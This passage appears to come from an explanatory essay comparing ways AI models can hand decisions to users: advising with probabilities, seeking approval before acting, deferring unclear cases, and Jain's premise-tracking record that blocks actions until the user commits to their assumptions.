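An assistant that only gives advice leaves the user free to apply their own values and anything else they know. It works best if the assistant gives a probability along with its recommendation. The owner with the damp ceiling can do more with "a 30% chance of a leak" than with "wait and see". This is also a sensible way to divide the work, since the assistant estimates the facts and the user decides how much each outcome matters. But the user must then weigh the two, and people with AI advice often do worse than the AI would have done alone.

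When an assistant needs approval before acting, it prepares a purchase or a plan and the user accepts or rejects it. This protects users from mistakes they can recognise. The man with two snowboards would have stopped that purchase immediately. But approval wouldn't have helped much with the prices that Haiku negotiated, since people found those deals just as fair.

Users may also reject a good proposal because it is hard to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe the chance of approval as

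1 / (1 + e^−κ(gain − effort)),

where gain is how much the user would benefit, effort is the burden of checking the proposal, and κ is how sharply the user responds to the difference. In one of their illustrations, κ is 1, the gain equals the size of the change, and the effort is half the square of its size. A change of size 1 has a 62% chance of approval. A change of size 3 would benefit the user three times as much but has only an 18% chance. An assistant that takes the refusal for dislike will draw the wrong conclusion about what the user wants. It could instead split the change into parts that are easier to check. The researchers tested their method only on simulated users.

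Deferral means that the assistant handles clear cases and passes the rest to the user. This saves the most time, provided that it asks about the right cases. Return to the damp ceiling, and suppose the assistant thinks the owner is equally likely to consider an ignored leak as bad as an unnecessary visit or nine times as bad. Asking which is true has the following value, measured in unnecessary visits:

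| Probability of a leak | Best choice without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | wait | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | call | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | call | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

As with the dropout questionnaire, the answer has value only when it could change the choice. An assistant that defers only when it doubts its own estimate would not take this into account, because it may be certain that the probability is 0.3 and still not know what the owner should do.

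Deferring when confidence is low can also fail because the cut-off is wrong, even if the score ranks cases perfectly, as in the triage cases. Designers would therefore have to set the cut-off using records of when the system was wrong. This design is riskier than it looks because models are overconfident about their own work and reluctant to ask about vague requests.

To expose assumptions that neither the user nor the assistant has noticed, Jain proposes keeping a record, outside the language model, of the goals, beliefs and standards of evidence on which a decision depends. Each premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The software blocks an important action until the user has committed to every premise the action depends on, or has knowingly overridden the block. To limit interruptions, the assistant asks about a premise only if changing it could change the recommendation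 and the answer is worth the user's time.

In Jain's example, a student scores 85% on practice exercises, and his physics teacher plans to move him on to harder material. The assistant marks as contested the plan's assumption that the score shows understanding, and suggests that the student explain the idea and apply it to a new case. He can't, so the teacher changes the plan. Asking an ordinary chatbot to justify its advice is easier, but Jain argues that a fluent justification can persuade without giving the user anything to check or revise later.

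Jain reports no experiment but predicts that users of such a system would wrongly accept or reject advice less often, and would decide faster without getting worse results. Researchers could test this by comparing the system with ordinary advice. The design's main weakness is that it can protect only against premises that someone has written down. The owner of two snowboards, for example, would have had to list the first one. Keeping the record also takes effort, which makes more sense for a rare decision that is hard to reverse than for buying a bag of ping-pong balls.
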